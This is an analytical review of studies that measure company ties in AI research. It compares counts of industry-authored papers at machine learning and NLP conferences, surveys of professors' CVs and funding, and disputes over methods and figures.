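The search could also produce false matches. It ignored capitalization and matched parts of words, except for a few short names such as "Intel", and the searched text included authors' names. A university paper by someone called Huber could therefore be counted as a paper from Uber. In ICML papers from 2017 onwards, the affiliations are at the bottom of the first column, so the program searched more text, which might mention a company for other reasons. Hagendorff and Meding describe their results as robust trends rather than exact numbers, which seems right. The missing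 companies probably matter more than the false matches, but nobody has checked this by hand on a sample of their papers.

Such checking takes a lot of work. Kotseruba and colleagues extracted the text automatically, but more than half of the papers failed at least one test for errors, and the team had to correct these by hand. They then standardised the names of institutions, because authors write "UCLA" on one paper and the university's full name on another. Theirs is the most careful of the three counts, though it covers only one branch of AI.

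### How much of the rise deep learning explains

Ahmed and Wahed also estimated how many company papers the AI conferences would have published without deep learning. They assumed that a few hidden trends affect company papers at all conferences, with a strength that differs by conference but stays fixed over time. They estimated the trends from the 47 other conferences, and the strength of the trends' effects at each AI conference from the years before 2012. They then predicted the number of company papers at each AI conference after 2012, and subtracted this from the actual number to estimate the effect of deep learning.

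On average, this came to 47 additional company papers per AI conference per year. Large technology firms wrote most of them. For the 46 technology companies on *Fortune* magazine's list of the world's 500 largest firms, the number of additional papers started small and reached about 180 per conference in 2019. Without the ten largest technology companies, the overall average drops from 47 to 20.

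Papers that companies wrote with universities increased by 41 per conference per year, while papers by companies alone increased by 8. The partners were mostly elite universities. Papers that companies wrote with the world's top 50 universities increased by 26, compared with 4 for universities ranked 301 to 500. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published about 14 fewer papers than the method predicted, and Ahmed and Wahed conclude that companies and elite universities crowded them out.

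Two checks support the estimate. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they applied the method to conferences on software engineering, a field that deep learning had changed little by then. They also found none when they pretended the breakthrough had come in 2009 and looked for a change before 2012.

However, the size of the effect depends on how one counts joint papers. When Ahmed and Wahed divided each paper among its authors and their institutions, their estimate fell from 47 additional papers to 26. They present this as confirmation, and the effect is in the same direction, but more than 40% of the original estimate came from counting every joint paper as a whole company paper. They also concede that the estimate may be too high for later years, because deep learning may have led companies to move researchers into AI from other areas, which would have reduced company papers at the conferences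 used for comparison.

### Company names in the acknowledgements of university papers

Hagendorff and Meding also searched the acknowledgements of the 6,632 purely academic papers for their 34 names, and found at least one of them in 15% to 20% of the papers. This share did not clearly change over the five years (0.5 percentage points a year, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to 1.5). It may be an underestimate, because only 79% of the papers had readable acknowledgements. If the share was calculated from all 6,632 papers, the rate among the readable ones is between 19% and 25%.

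A company's name can appear in a paper's acknowledgements for many reasons. Researchers may be reporting a grant from Google or a free graphics card from Nvidia, or thanking a friend at Microsoft for comments on a draft. They may also mention renting computers from Amazon, in which case the money went from them to the company. The search counts all of these the same way. Hagendorff and Meding see the result as a sign that conflicts of interest are present in many academic papers, but thanks to a friend are weak evidence of that. Their figure is best read as the share of university papers that mention a company, and it is unknown how many of those papers were company-funded. Later studies, including the one by Gnewuch and Ruas, set out to count company funding itself.

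Hagendorff and Meding then searched the full set of papers for "conflict of interest", its plural and "disclosure", and found conflict-of-interest statements in three papers, or 0.03%. The rate was 1.4% in the leading medical journals of the 1990s, which had policies on competing interests.

The number is low mostly because conferences did not ask for disclosures. NeurIPS first required a financial disclosure in 2020, after the last papers in the sample. A search for these phrases would also miss statements headed "competing interests".

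Hagendorff and Meding conclude from the three statements that authors rarely disclose conflicts of interest. They could count only ties that were visible in a paper's affiliation line or acknowledgements, though. The study shows that formal declarations hardly existed at these conferences before 2020, but it does not measure how many ties went undisclosed.

### What company papers were about

One worry about industry ties is that companies will change what a field studies. Hagendorff and Meding tested whether company papers took up new topics earlier than academic ones. They searched for "adversarial", as in adversarial training, where one network tries to fool another, and "reinforcement", as in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. Both techniques were becoming popular at the time. The share of papers with these words was 11.5 percentage points higher for companies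 than for universities (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 17.7). At NeurIPS and ICML, universities were about two years behind companies.

This is weaker evidence of innovation than it looks. Hagendorff and Meding chose words for techniques that had already become popular, so their search left out ideas that companies had promoted without success. The search also covered bibliographies, so a paper could match because of a single reference with "adversarial" in its title.

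In computer vision, Kotseruba and colleagues found no such difference. They statistically sorted papers into 20 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, and most topics rose and fell at about the same time in academia and industry. But only 548 of the papers came from companies alone, so the industry group consisted mainly of joint papers with universities, and any difference between academia and industry would be hard to see.

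Hagendorff and Meding also searched for words about social impact, such as "privacy", "security", "AI safety" and the fragments "fairn" and "ethic". The share of papers with at least one of these terms grew by 3.2 percentage points a year. It was 3.1 points lower for companies than for universities, a difference that was only just statistically significant (0.2 to 6.0). Mixed papers did not differ from academic ones. Hagendorff and Meding infer that universities have no ethical "superiority" over companies in this respect.

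The data support that claim only for the use of certain words. A paper that develops a way to protect users' privacy counts the same as one that mentions privacy in its last sentence. The fragment "transpar" presumably also matched computer vision papers about glass and other transparent objects. The search could not show whether university authors were more willing to criticise a company's products, where one would most expect a tie to matter.

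*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) annotated 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers by hand, sentence by sentence. Of these, 98 did not mention possible negative effects of the work.

### The most-cited papers

The same 100 papers give the best early figures on industry ties in influential research. Birhane and colleagues chose the most-cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and recorded the authors' affiliations and the funders named in each paper. The share with a company author rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. When they also counted company funding as a tie, the share for the later papers was 79%, nearly twice the share for the earlier papers on the same measure.

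They also report that the presence of Big Tech firms such as Google and Microsoft rose from 21% to 66%. It is unclear whether the 66% is a share of the companies connected to the papers or of the papers themselves, because they seem to describe it both ways. If it is a share of papers, it must count funding as well as authorship, since only 55% of the papers had an author from any company.

*Automating Ambiguity* contains another version of the same analysis, in which 71% of the later papers have a company author, rather than 55%, and the Big Tech share rises from 11% to 58%. The 24% and 79% figures are the same in both versions. The conference paper is the better one to cite, but a 16-point difference in a hand count of so few papers is a reason to treat its 55% as approximate. If each period contributed about 50 papers, chance alone could also move that figure by about 13 points in either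 direction. Neither problem could account for the rise from 24%.

The share of influential machine-learning papers with company authors, 55%, is close to the 59% for highly cited clinical trials.

Company authors were more common on the highly cited machine-learning papers than at the conferences in general, where Ahmed and Wahed's figures for 2019 were 30% and 35%. Other citation counts fit this pattern. Hagendorff and Meding used a statistical model to compare papers from the same conference and year. They estimated that papers by companies alone received about 2.7 times as many citations as purely academic papers (e^0.985, where 0.985 is the model's coefficient), and that mixed papers received about 1.7 times as many. Kotseruba and colleagues counted only citations between vision conference papers and found an average of 23 for papers by companies alone, 11 for mixed papers and 10 for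 academic ones.

Company authorship may not be the cause of the higher citation counts. Hagendorff and Meding point out that companies hire academics whose work is already widely cited. Those researchers would probably have attracted citations anywhere. Kotseruba and colleagues tested whether companies gained citations by releasing their code more often, and found that companies and universities released code about equally often.

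Another ranking of influential papers puts universities further ahead. *Comparing Corporate and University Publication Activity in AI/ML*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that papers by university authors alone had been a stable majority of each year's 100 most-cited machine-learning papers since 2010. Birhane and colleagues' 55% implies that such papers were at most 45% of their later sample. Both results can be right, because Birhane and colleagues looked only at NeurIPS and ICML, where large companies are especially active, while CSET's ranking covers machine learning as a whole.

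The choice of years makes a difference too. Kotseruba and colleagues ranked vision papers by a score that gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves widely cited. Papers with only academic authors made up 67 of the top 100 for the whole decade. In the yearly rankings, papers with company authors moved ahead in 2018, and the two groups were nearly equal in 2019.

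## What researchers' CVs showed, 2020 to 2023

If a professor interned at Microsoft as a student, won a Google award five years ago and spent her last sabbatical at Meta, her CV probably lists all three, but her paper may name only her university and a government grant. The two CV studies of computing researchers covered professors at four leading universities and authors at a large NLP conference.

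Percentages from CVs are far higher than those from papers, partly because they describe people instead of papers and most include ties from any point in a career. The ICMJE's 2009 form for medical authors went back only 36 months, so authors using it would not have had to disclose many of the ties on a CV.

### Professors at four universities

In 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla went through the faculty lists of the computer science departments at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They left out retired professors and anyone without a tenure-track research post, which left 267 people. They asked three questions about each professor:

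- Had a Big Tech company given the professor a grant, an award or similar funding?
- Had one paid for any part of the professor's doctoral or postdoctoral years?
- Had the professor ever worked for one, including as an intern, consultant or visiting researcher?

The answer could be yes, no or, if the professor's website had too little information, unknown. Big Tech meant Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, OpenAI and the start-up Element AI. A grant from Adobe, Oracle or Sony did not count. The brothers kept the list short because they reasoned that a longer one would only strengthen their conclusions.

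Of the 149 professors whose funding could be determined, 77 (52%) had received money directly from one of these companies. Including student funding and jobs raised the share to 125 of 148 (84%).

| Professors and kind of tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 267: direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| All 267: any financial tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
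| 135 who work on AI: direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| 135 who work on AI: any financial tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56–93% |
| 49 who wrote on AI ethics: direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| 49 who wrote on AI ethics: any financial tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

The 49 professors in the ethics group had published at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. The share with direct funding from companies was 58%, the same as among AI professors in general. If companies were trying to win over their likely critics, one might expect a higher share in the ethics group.

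The paper's breakdown by university contains an error. For AI professors with any tie, the Stanford and Berkeley rows repeat the figures for the ethics group, so they cover 30 people instead of the two universities' 62 AI professors. The totals still add up to 135, so they are probably right, but the rows for individual universities are unreliable.

### What the missing CVs could hide

The 52% leaves out the 118 professors, 44% of the total, whose funding the brothers could not establish. The last column of the table shows how much the unknown cases could change each result. If none of the 118 had direct funding, the true share would be 77/267, or 29%. If all of them did, it would be 195/267, or 73%. For any financial tie, the same calculation gives a range from 125/267, or 47%, to 244/267, or 91%.

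Most of these professors almost certainly had some financial tie, because only nine of the 119 unknown cases would need to have one. It is plausible but far from certain that Big Tech had funded most of them, which would require 57 of the 118 professors whose Big Tech funding is unknown to have received it.

The method gives a reason to doubt that the unknown professors resembled the others, as the 52% assumes. A professor counted as a yes if their web page mentioned a single Google award, even if it contained little else, but as a no only if the page was detailed enough to make an unlisted award unlikely. Professors with sparse web pages therefore tend to enter the known group only if they happen to mention a company, which pushes the percentage up. The brothers also treated every published CV as complete, so a professor who had left off an old award counted as a no, which pushes the percentage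 down. The possible ranges were calculated as if every yes and no were correct, so they don't account for this second error.

Later accounts often dropped the condition that a professor's funding had to be known. WIRED's *Many Top AI Researchers Get Financial Backing From Big Tech* (2020) kept it, reporting that the 58% applied to 83 AI professors and that 52 others were undetermined. A short Slashdot post about that article, with the same title, gave 58% as the share of all faculty at the four universities. Hassanpour, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Big Tech Companies' Impact on Research*, a report for a university ethics course, applied the figure to all AI ethics faculty there. Their mistake is partly understandable, because Abdalla and Abdalla also drop the condition in one sentence of their own paper, which says that a majority of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money".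 The present tense in that sentence is also misleading, because some of the awards may have been many years old.

### Ten of seventeen commentaries

Abdalla and Abdalla also examined who writes about AI ethics for a general scientific audience. They searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentaries published after 2015 that contained "machine learning" and a word such as "fairness", "bias" or "racist", and found 68. Removing pieces by the journals' own journalists left 51, of which 17 dealt with AI's effects on society. Ten of these 17 (59%) had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to Big Tech, such as a faculty award or a former consulting job.

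There are so few papers that a single one changes the result by six percentage points. The brothers also don't report how many authors' ties they couldn't determine, so they may have missed some.

Gnewuch and Ruas later cited this result as 59% of the papers on ethical and societal implications "published in top AI journals". But *Nature* and *Science* cover all of science, and Abdalla and Abdalla chose them because they are not technical journals. The papers were also opinion pieces, whereas someone reading Gnewuch and Ruas would probably imagine hundreds of research articles. It is safer to cite the result as 10 of 17 commentaries in *Nature* and *Science*.

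### Authors at ACL 2022

In 2023 Abdalla and colleagues, a larger team that included one of the brothers, published a study of NLP researchers' CVs alongside an automated count of company names across the ACL Anthology. For the CV study, they randomly picked one author from each paper at the 2022 ACL conference, never choosing the same person twice, which gave them 701 people. European data protection law required them to notify everyone on the list. Nine people asked to be removed, and the team dropped 11 more it could not reach, leaving 681.

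Of these authors, 30% worked for a company, most often Microsoft. Among faculty with enough information online, 66% had received company funding such as grants or research awards. Among students, 74% had won a company scholarship or interned at a company. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had awarded 18% of the grants the team recorded, more than any other company.

For these figures, the team recorded any company it found on a CV, not only Big Tech, which may be one reason why 66% is higher than the 52% at the four universities. The company list also includes the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, so a few of the recorded ties may not be industry ties.

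The results differed by region:

| Group | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who worked for a company | 35% | 31% | 19% |
| Faculty who had received company funding | 72% | 69% | 38% |
| Students with a company scholarship or internship | 81% | 75% | 65% |

People are grouped by where they worked, so a Chinese student at an American university counts under the United States. European faculty were only about half as likely as American faculty to have had company funding, but European students were much closer to American ones. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that younger Europeans may be more open to industry money, or more dependent on it, though they warn against reading a trend into one conference. Some of the apparent change between generations could also come from a difference in what was counted. The student figure includes internships, while the faculty figure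 covers only grants and awards, so an internship a European professor did at Google as a student would not count.

The study does not report how many faculty or students had enough information online, so the possible ranges for its figures can't be calculated, but they could be wide. If 44% of the faculty were unknown, as in the study of four universities, the true share behind the 66% figure could be anywhere from 37% to 81%.

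To test how reliable the search was, another member of the team repeated it for 20 authors. The two searches agreed in 85% of cases on whether an author had any company grants, in 75% on past company jobs and in 71% on internships. They agreed less often on the exact list of companies, in 54% of cases for grants and 43% for internships. With 20 authors, every percentage would be a multiple of five, so the 71%, 54% and 43% figures must come from fewer people.

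Most disagreements arose because one searcher found a tie and the other recorded "unknown". Search engines had shown them results in different orders, and they only had to read an author's main page. They rarely recorded contradictory facts, so the ties they found are probably real, but the internship figure in particular depends on who searched.

### Job records and a faculty survey

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) used US Census Bureau job records instead of CVs. They linked these records to researchers' published papers and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Among those whose main job was at a university, the share with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. That share did not change among scientists in general. Second jobs in industry provided 6.3% of the AI researchers' earnings in the earlier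 period and 7.6% in the later one.

The 11.5% share and the 84% from the four universities measure different things. The 11.5% comes from job records and counts people who held two jobs at the same time. It leaves out an internship from ten years earlier, as well as research grants, which companies pay to the university. It also leaves out consulting fees, which American companies report on a separate tax form, and Akcigit and colleagues say they underestimate second jobs for this reason. On the other hand, the 11.5% includes second jobs of every kind, and "industry" in their study means any employer that is not a college or university.

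The same records show that counting papers understates how many researchers work in industry. By 2019, 68% of AI researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001, while industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. Three years after moving to industry, researchers published about 64% fewer papers than comparable colleagues who had moved between universities.

Professors who hold both a university and a company job may also be spending more time at the company than they once did. Several universities told the Computing Community Consortium (2019), an American research-policy body, that such joint posts had become more common. They said professors had typically spent one day a week at a company, but many now spent half the week there and some spent four days. Wright (2024), who invited departments to describe their arrangements for *CRA-Industry Dual Appointment Community Survey*,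 also noted a rise in such posts. Both reports rely on the impressions of people in the field, not on counts.

By contrast, the *Survey of Computer Science Faculty*, a commercial market research report, found that only a small percentage of the professors surveyed had received pay or research support from any of twelve leading technology firms. Its respondents came from a range of institutions, whereas the Abdallas chose four of the richest and most prestigious departments in North America. Company money may be concentrated in such places, as Ahmed and Wahed found for joint papers. The Abdallas warn that their results do not apply to all academics.

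### The tobacco comparison

People argued more about the title of the Abdallas' paper, *The Grey Hoodie Project: Big Tobacco, Big Tech, and the Threat on Academic Integrity*, than about its numbers. The name refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists.

In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers and promised to cooperate with public health researchers. They set up a council to fund independent science, and by 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. But lawyers usually chose the projects. They turned down proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive, and paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking.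 Some of this work was good science, and it helped the companies in court. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had accepted the council's grants.

Abdalla and Abdalla conclude from this history that an industry can gain four things by funding universities: a better public image, influence over universities' decisions and events, influence over what researchers study, and contact with academics who will support it in public. They then look for each in the technology industry. At least two Big Tech firms had been among the top sponsors of NeurIPS every year since 2015. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the conference's workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser with a current or recent Big Tech affiliation. The exception was a workshop on AI in finance, which featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Abdalla and Abdalla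 also cite a Reuters report on internal documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

They do not claim that technology companies are trying to manipulate academia, because the tobacco companies' motives became known only through lawsuits, and no lawsuit has opened the technology companies' files in the same way. They also concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm damages democracy than that a smoker has died of cancer. They acknowledge that even a critic may have to accept a tie, because researchers often need a company's permission to study its systems. WIRED reported that Mohamed Abdalla did not believe any of the professors had acted unethically.

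The brothers admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for its emotional effect. Computer scientists who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research, and took conflicts of interest more seriously once tobacco came up. The comparison may be good teaching, but it is a weak argument, because corruption in tobacco grants is not evidence about Google's grants. The tobacco case is convincing because internal documents show lawyers rejecting inconvenient research, while a CV shows only that a researcher took a job or some money.

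CVs also make it hard to test whether ties affect what people write. Of the 33 ethics researchers whose financial ties could be determined, only one had none to Big Tech, so there is no independent group to compare with the rest. They divide more evenly on direct funding, which 19 had received and 14 had not. Comparing what these two groups had written about the companies would have been informative, but the brothers did not do this.

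Their case is stronger where it does not depend on the comparison with tobacco. Professors need grants, and if they know which topics companies like to fund, some will adjust their plans without being asked. Early readers objected that peer review would catch biased work. The brothers replied that medical researchers also have peer review and never regarded it as a solution, and the Cochrane findings on drug trials support them. Reviewers also cannot notice that a study was never proposed, because they see only the papers they receive.

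In 2017 Google dismissed a critical report about its funding of academics on the grounds that Oracle, a competitor, had funded the group behind it. That objection supports the brothers' argument that funding can influence research. Mohamed Abdalla had once interned at Google, so he would count as having a Big Tech tie under his own rules.

### The case for company money

Many people in computing see company money as normal and useful. WIRED called industry funding of universities "nothing new" and part of a healthy exchange of people and ideas. Abdalla and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that research-policy scholars mostly take a favourable view, and cite studies in which industry funding was associated with more publications and patents. Philosophers of science mostly see it as corrosive. The team recommended a central database of researchers' financial ties to companies, and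 steps to prevent monopolies in research that needs huge computing infrastructure, but did not try to settle whether industry's presence does more good or harm.

Professional bodies have encouraged closer ties. The Computing Research Association's *Breadth of Practices in Academia-Industry Relationships* (2025) summarises a workshop for professors, university leaders and company researchers. Participants named limited access to cloud computing and graphics processors as a barrier to collaboration, and recommended remedies including dual appointments and internships. The CV studies count these same ties as a possible problem. A white paper described in the Computing Community Consortium's *New Joint CRA Whitepaper Highlights Industry Engagement in Academic Research* goes further, proposing long-term company funding and a larger role for industry in university teaching.

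Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) suggested that federal funding cuts might hurt AI research less than other fields in the United States, partly because companies pay for some of it. Companies also support permanent posts. At the University of Toronto, one of the four universities the Abdallas studied, Google is helping to pay for a professorship named after Geoffrey Hinton, according to the university's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence*.

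The main worry about industry ties is that they affect which questions researchers choose, and an increase in papers and patents does not resolve it. An internship could make a student more productive but less inclined to investigate the company that hired her. Kirkham (2022) argues in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* that the field's dependence on companies, which sponsor its conferences and provide much of its funding, may restrict academic freedom. If public funding shrinks, company grants will become more valuable to researchers and harder to refuse.

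The two sides are closer than the tobacco comparison suggests, because Abdalla and Abdalla accept company funding for most technical problems. They want financial independence for researchers who study the effects of technology on society, and propose moving AI ethics out of computer science departments. They also doubt that disclosure is enough, and favour ending or sharply reducing these researchers' industry ties. That would be a drastic step for AI ethics at the four universities, where at least 65% of the professors who had written on the subject had a tie at some point in their careers.

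Philosophers, who might be expected to supply some of that independent criticism, now have a similar problem. *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (O'Connor and Callender, July 2026) introduced an open letter warning that ties between philosophers and AI companies had become especially common. More than 150 people signed the letter within days, according to *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a commentary on it. The signatories ask journals to require philosophers to disclose company money, but they do not ask philosophers to give it up.

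## Company authors in NLP papers: two counts that disagree

Two studies have searched tens of thousands of papers in the ACL Anthology for company authors. Abdalla and colleagues found a company affiliation on 14% of papers from 2022, while Bosten and Kleinberg found one on 36%. The two teams looked for different companies in different sets of papers, and their programs probably made different mistakes. Two smaller counts are closer to the higher figure.

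### How Abdalla and colleagues counted

Abdalla and colleagues started with the whole Anthology, 78,187 papers from 1965 to 2022. They took the affiliations from the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, a collection of papers whose text software has divided into parts. They searched the affiliations for the 100 largest technology companies by market value, including alternative names such as "Facebook" for Meta. They used fuzzy matching, which accepts slightly misspelt names, because text extracted from old PDFs contains many errors.

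The search found 45 of the 100 companies. The share of papers with at least one of them rose from 1.5% in 1995 to 5% in 2017 and 14% in 2022. Companies were most common at the largest conferences. At ACL, their share rose from 5% in 2013–2015 to 20% in 2019–2021. At EMNLP, a conference on empirical methods in NLP, it rose from 3% to about 25%.

The companies differed in what they studied and how often others cited their papers. Microsoft published on all 15 of the most common topics, while Alphabet concentrated on machine translation and Salesforce on dialogue systems. Meta's median paper received about 8 citations a year, compared with 2.8 for Microsoft, 3.2 for Stanford and 2.1 for Carnegie Mellon.

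Abdalla and colleagues also give a percentage for each company, including 12% for Microsoft, 8% for IBM and 7% for Alphabet. A footnote describes these as shares of all papers, but Microsoft cannot have appeared on 12% of the papers since 1965, because all the companies together appeared on only 5% of papers in 2017 and 14% in 2022. The percentages must have a smaller denominator, perhaps the papers on which the program recognised an institution, so it would be wrong to cite them as a company's share of NLP research.

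### How Bosten and Kleinberg counted

Bosten and Kleinberg covered only ACL's own venues (its conferences, their workshops and two journals) from 2000 to 2024. They extracted affiliations from the PDF files and kept 58,687 papers after excluding unreadable files and 663 papers with more than 100 references or authors.

Bosten and Kleinberg labelled the affiliations using search patterns, which they revised after inspecting the results. The company pattern contains brand names such as "Meta" and "Uber" and legal endings such as "Ltd". Another pattern picks out universities, research institutes and non-profits. The program labelled 99.62% of the affiliations, but some of those labels may be wrong, and the paper does not report a test against a hand-labelled sample.

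They found at least one company author on 16,226 papers, or 27.65%. The yearly share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. The share also varied by venue. The last column of this table, calculated from their yearly totals, shows how many of each venue's papers are recent.

| Venue | Papers | With a company author | Published in 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
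| EMNLP | 13,917 | 35% | 72% |
| ACL | 13,911 | 32% | 63% |
| *Transactions of the ACL* (journal) | 647 | 32% | 57% |
| NAACL (North American conference) | 5,467 | 30% | 56% |
| EACL (European conference) | 2,991 | 24% | 71% |
| *Computational Linguistics* (journal) | 720 | 23% | 14% |
| SemEval (shared tasks) | 2,598 | 21% | 46% |
| Workshops | 14,617 | 18% | 11% |

Some of the difference between EMNLP and the workshops is due to the age of the papers. Most of the EMNLP papers date from 2020 or later, when company authors were common at every venue, while most of the workshop papers are older. But age doesn't explain all of the difference, because Bosten and Kleinberg compared the two year by year and found that the difference grew from 2016. EACL's low share can't be due to age, because 71% of its papers are recent. It fits the CV study, in which European authors were less likely than American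 ones to work for a company.

Bosten and Kleinberg also write that NAACL has a substantially higher share of company papers than AACL, the Asia-Pacific conference, but their table gives 30% for both.

Changes in the mix of venues may also exaggerate the rise over time. Workshop papers made up 1,265 of the 4,043 papers from 2019 but only 17 of the 5,133 from 2021. ACL conferences kept holding workshops, so the later workshop papers are either missing or filed under the conferences that hosted them. If they are missing, that alone would have raised companies' overall share from about 26% in 2018 to 30% in 2022, with their shares of workshop papers and of other papers each held at the long-run average. This could explain a good part of the rise to 36%, but not the steep increase at EMNLP itself.

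### Why the results differ

The gap is smaller, but still large, when one compares the same conferences instead of the whole Anthology.

| Papers | Abdalla and colleagues | Bosten and Kleinberg |
|---|---|---|
| All venues, 2017 | 5% | Under 25% |
| All venues, 2022 | 14% | 36% |
| ACL | 20% (2019–2021) | 32% (2000–2024) |
| EMNLP | About 25% (2019–2021) | 35% (2000–2024) |

The list of companies is one obvious cause. Abdalla and colleagues wanted a list they had not chosen themselves, and accepted that it would leave out private firms such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. They call it a New York Stock Exchange list, but it must cover other exchanges too, because it includes Microsoft and Alphabet, which trade on Nasdaq, and Tencent, which trades in Hong Kong. Their table of results also lacks start-ups, banks, and two private Chinese companies that publish a lot of NLP research, Huawei and ByteDance.

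The study applies an October 2022 list of the largest companies to papers from as early as 1965. AT&T and Xerox had well-known language research laboratories around 2000, but neither appears in the table of results. Such a list will miss more of the company authors in older papers, which makes the rise look steeper than it was.

The choice of papers explains less of the difference. Up to 2022, Bosten and Kleinberg have 44,087 papers and Abdalla and colleagues have 78,187, including those from non-ACL conferences such as COLING. Including the additional venues lowers the overall share if companies rarely publish there. But the 36% for 2022 represents about 1,900 papers with a company author. To lower that share to 14%, a larger collection would need about 8,300 more papers from that year, none with a company author. That would bring the year's total to about 13,600, more than a sixth of everything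 in the Anthology since 1965.

The 14% is also lower because of when the data were collected. Abdalla and colleagues downloaded their texts in August 2022 and their list of papers in October, before EMNLP took place in December. Their figure for 2022 therefore leaves out the conference where companies are most common. About a third of Bosten and Kleinberg's papers for that year came from EMNLP.

Abdalla and colleagues probably also missed many authors from companies on their list. They report 23,606 extracted affiliations for 78,187 papers, but don't explain whether this counts each institution once per paper or each distinct name once across the whole collection. In the first case, at least 70% of the papers had no readable affiliation, and these papers could only lower the company share. In the second, there is no such problem. However, a company share of 3% at EMNLP in 2013–2015 would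 mean only about 22 papers from all 100 companies combined, which seems too few.

Their CV study also suggests that the 14% is too low. It sampled one author from each ACL 2022 paper, and 30% of those sampled worked for a company. At least 30% of the papers should then have a company author, and probably many more, since co-authors also count. Some people may have moved to a company after writing their paper, and the CV study included companies of every size. Even so, 30% is hard to reconcile with the 20% that the automated search found at ACL in 2019–2021.

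### False matches

Both programs could also have matched companies that a paper didn't name. Abdalla and colleagues describe a search that allows fewer than two wrong characters, but the pattern they print allows two. With two errors, "data" matches "meta", so a department of data science could count as Meta. "Main", as in Frankfurt am Main, matches "FAIR", the abbreviation for Meta's research laboratory. Such false matches can't have been common, or the shares of papers with company authors would be much higher.

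Some of the results look wrong, though. York University in Toronto has more highly cited papers than New York University, presumably because the program also found "York University" inside "New York University". Mexico ranks fourth among the countries where company authors work, ahead of the United Kingdom and India. These mistakes don't affect the company shares directly, but they suggest the extracted data were noisy.

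In Bosten and Kleinberg's study, the risk of false matches comes from short brand names. If the search matches parts of words, "Uber" will match the Federal University of Uberlândia in Brazil. The paper gives only a few examples from each pattern, and the rest are in the code published with the data. Checking a few hundred labels by hand would show how common such mistakes are.

False matches would inflate the company share most in the early years. If the program wrongly found a company on 10% of purely academic papers, a true share of 15% would appear as 23.5%, an increase of more than half, while a true share of 29% would appear as 36%, an increase of about a quarter. This may be one reason Bosten and Kleinberg find high shares in the early 2000s, before deep learning drew companies to the field.

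The yearly company share fell at first but did not drop below 25% until 2002, and the earliest years contain few papers. The 406 papers from 2000 include 88 from a conference on applied NLP, where company authors are to be expected, and only 40 from ACL. Bosten and Kleinberg report that removing the applied conference did not change the results. Laboratories such as those of AT&T and Xerox probably account for some of the early company papers, so the high shares may be partly real.

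### Checks against two other counts

A third count classified authors by type of institution rather than by a list of large companies or by brand names. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, studied 17,783 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL between 2000 and 2022. They looked up each author's institution in a research registry that sorts institutions into types such as "education", "company" and "government", and filled the gaps by hand and from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. Of the 17,783 papers, 1,409 (7.92%) had only company authors and 3,652 (20.54%) had authors from both companies and universities, so 28.46% had at least one company author.

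Bosten and Kleinberg's table implies that about 33% of papers at the same three conferences had a company author, but it includes 2023 and 2024, when company authors were more common. If the share in those two years was 36% to 40%, the share up to 2022 was 29% to 31%. The two counts would then differ by at most about three percentage points, even though they identified companies differently. So false matches probably did not inflate the main-conference figures by much, unless missed companies cancelled them out, but the workshop figures remain unchecked.

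For the other check, a survey of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, investigators labelled the affiliations by hand and found a company on 44 papers. If the sample was random, the 95% confidence interval for the whole conference is about 35% to 54%. Bosten and Kleinberg's 36% for all venues in 2022 is near the lower end of this range, which is plausible because EMNLP attracts more company papers than most venues. The 25% that Abdalla and colleagues found for EMNLP in 2019–2021 is well below the range.

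| Count | Papers | Companies included | Share with a company author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and colleagues | Whole Anthology, 2022 (without EMNLP) | 100 largest technology firms | 14% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | ACL venues, 2022 | Any the patterns recognise | 36% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, 2000–2022 | Any classed as a company | 28% |
| Hand-labelled survey | 100 EMNLP papers, 2022 | Any the investigators recognised | 44% |

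The level Bosten and Kleinberg report is therefore better supported for companies of all kinds. The 14% is best read as a minimum for the largest technology firms, not as an estimate for industry as a whole.

### Papers by companies alone

The counts differ more for papers that companies wrote without universities. Bosten and Kleinberg found 1,574 of them, or 2.68% of their total, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 7.92%. The choice of venues cannot explain the gap. Even if all 1,574 papers had appeared at ACL, EMNLP or NAACL before 2023, which is very unlikely, they would make up only 7.1% of the papers from those conferences.

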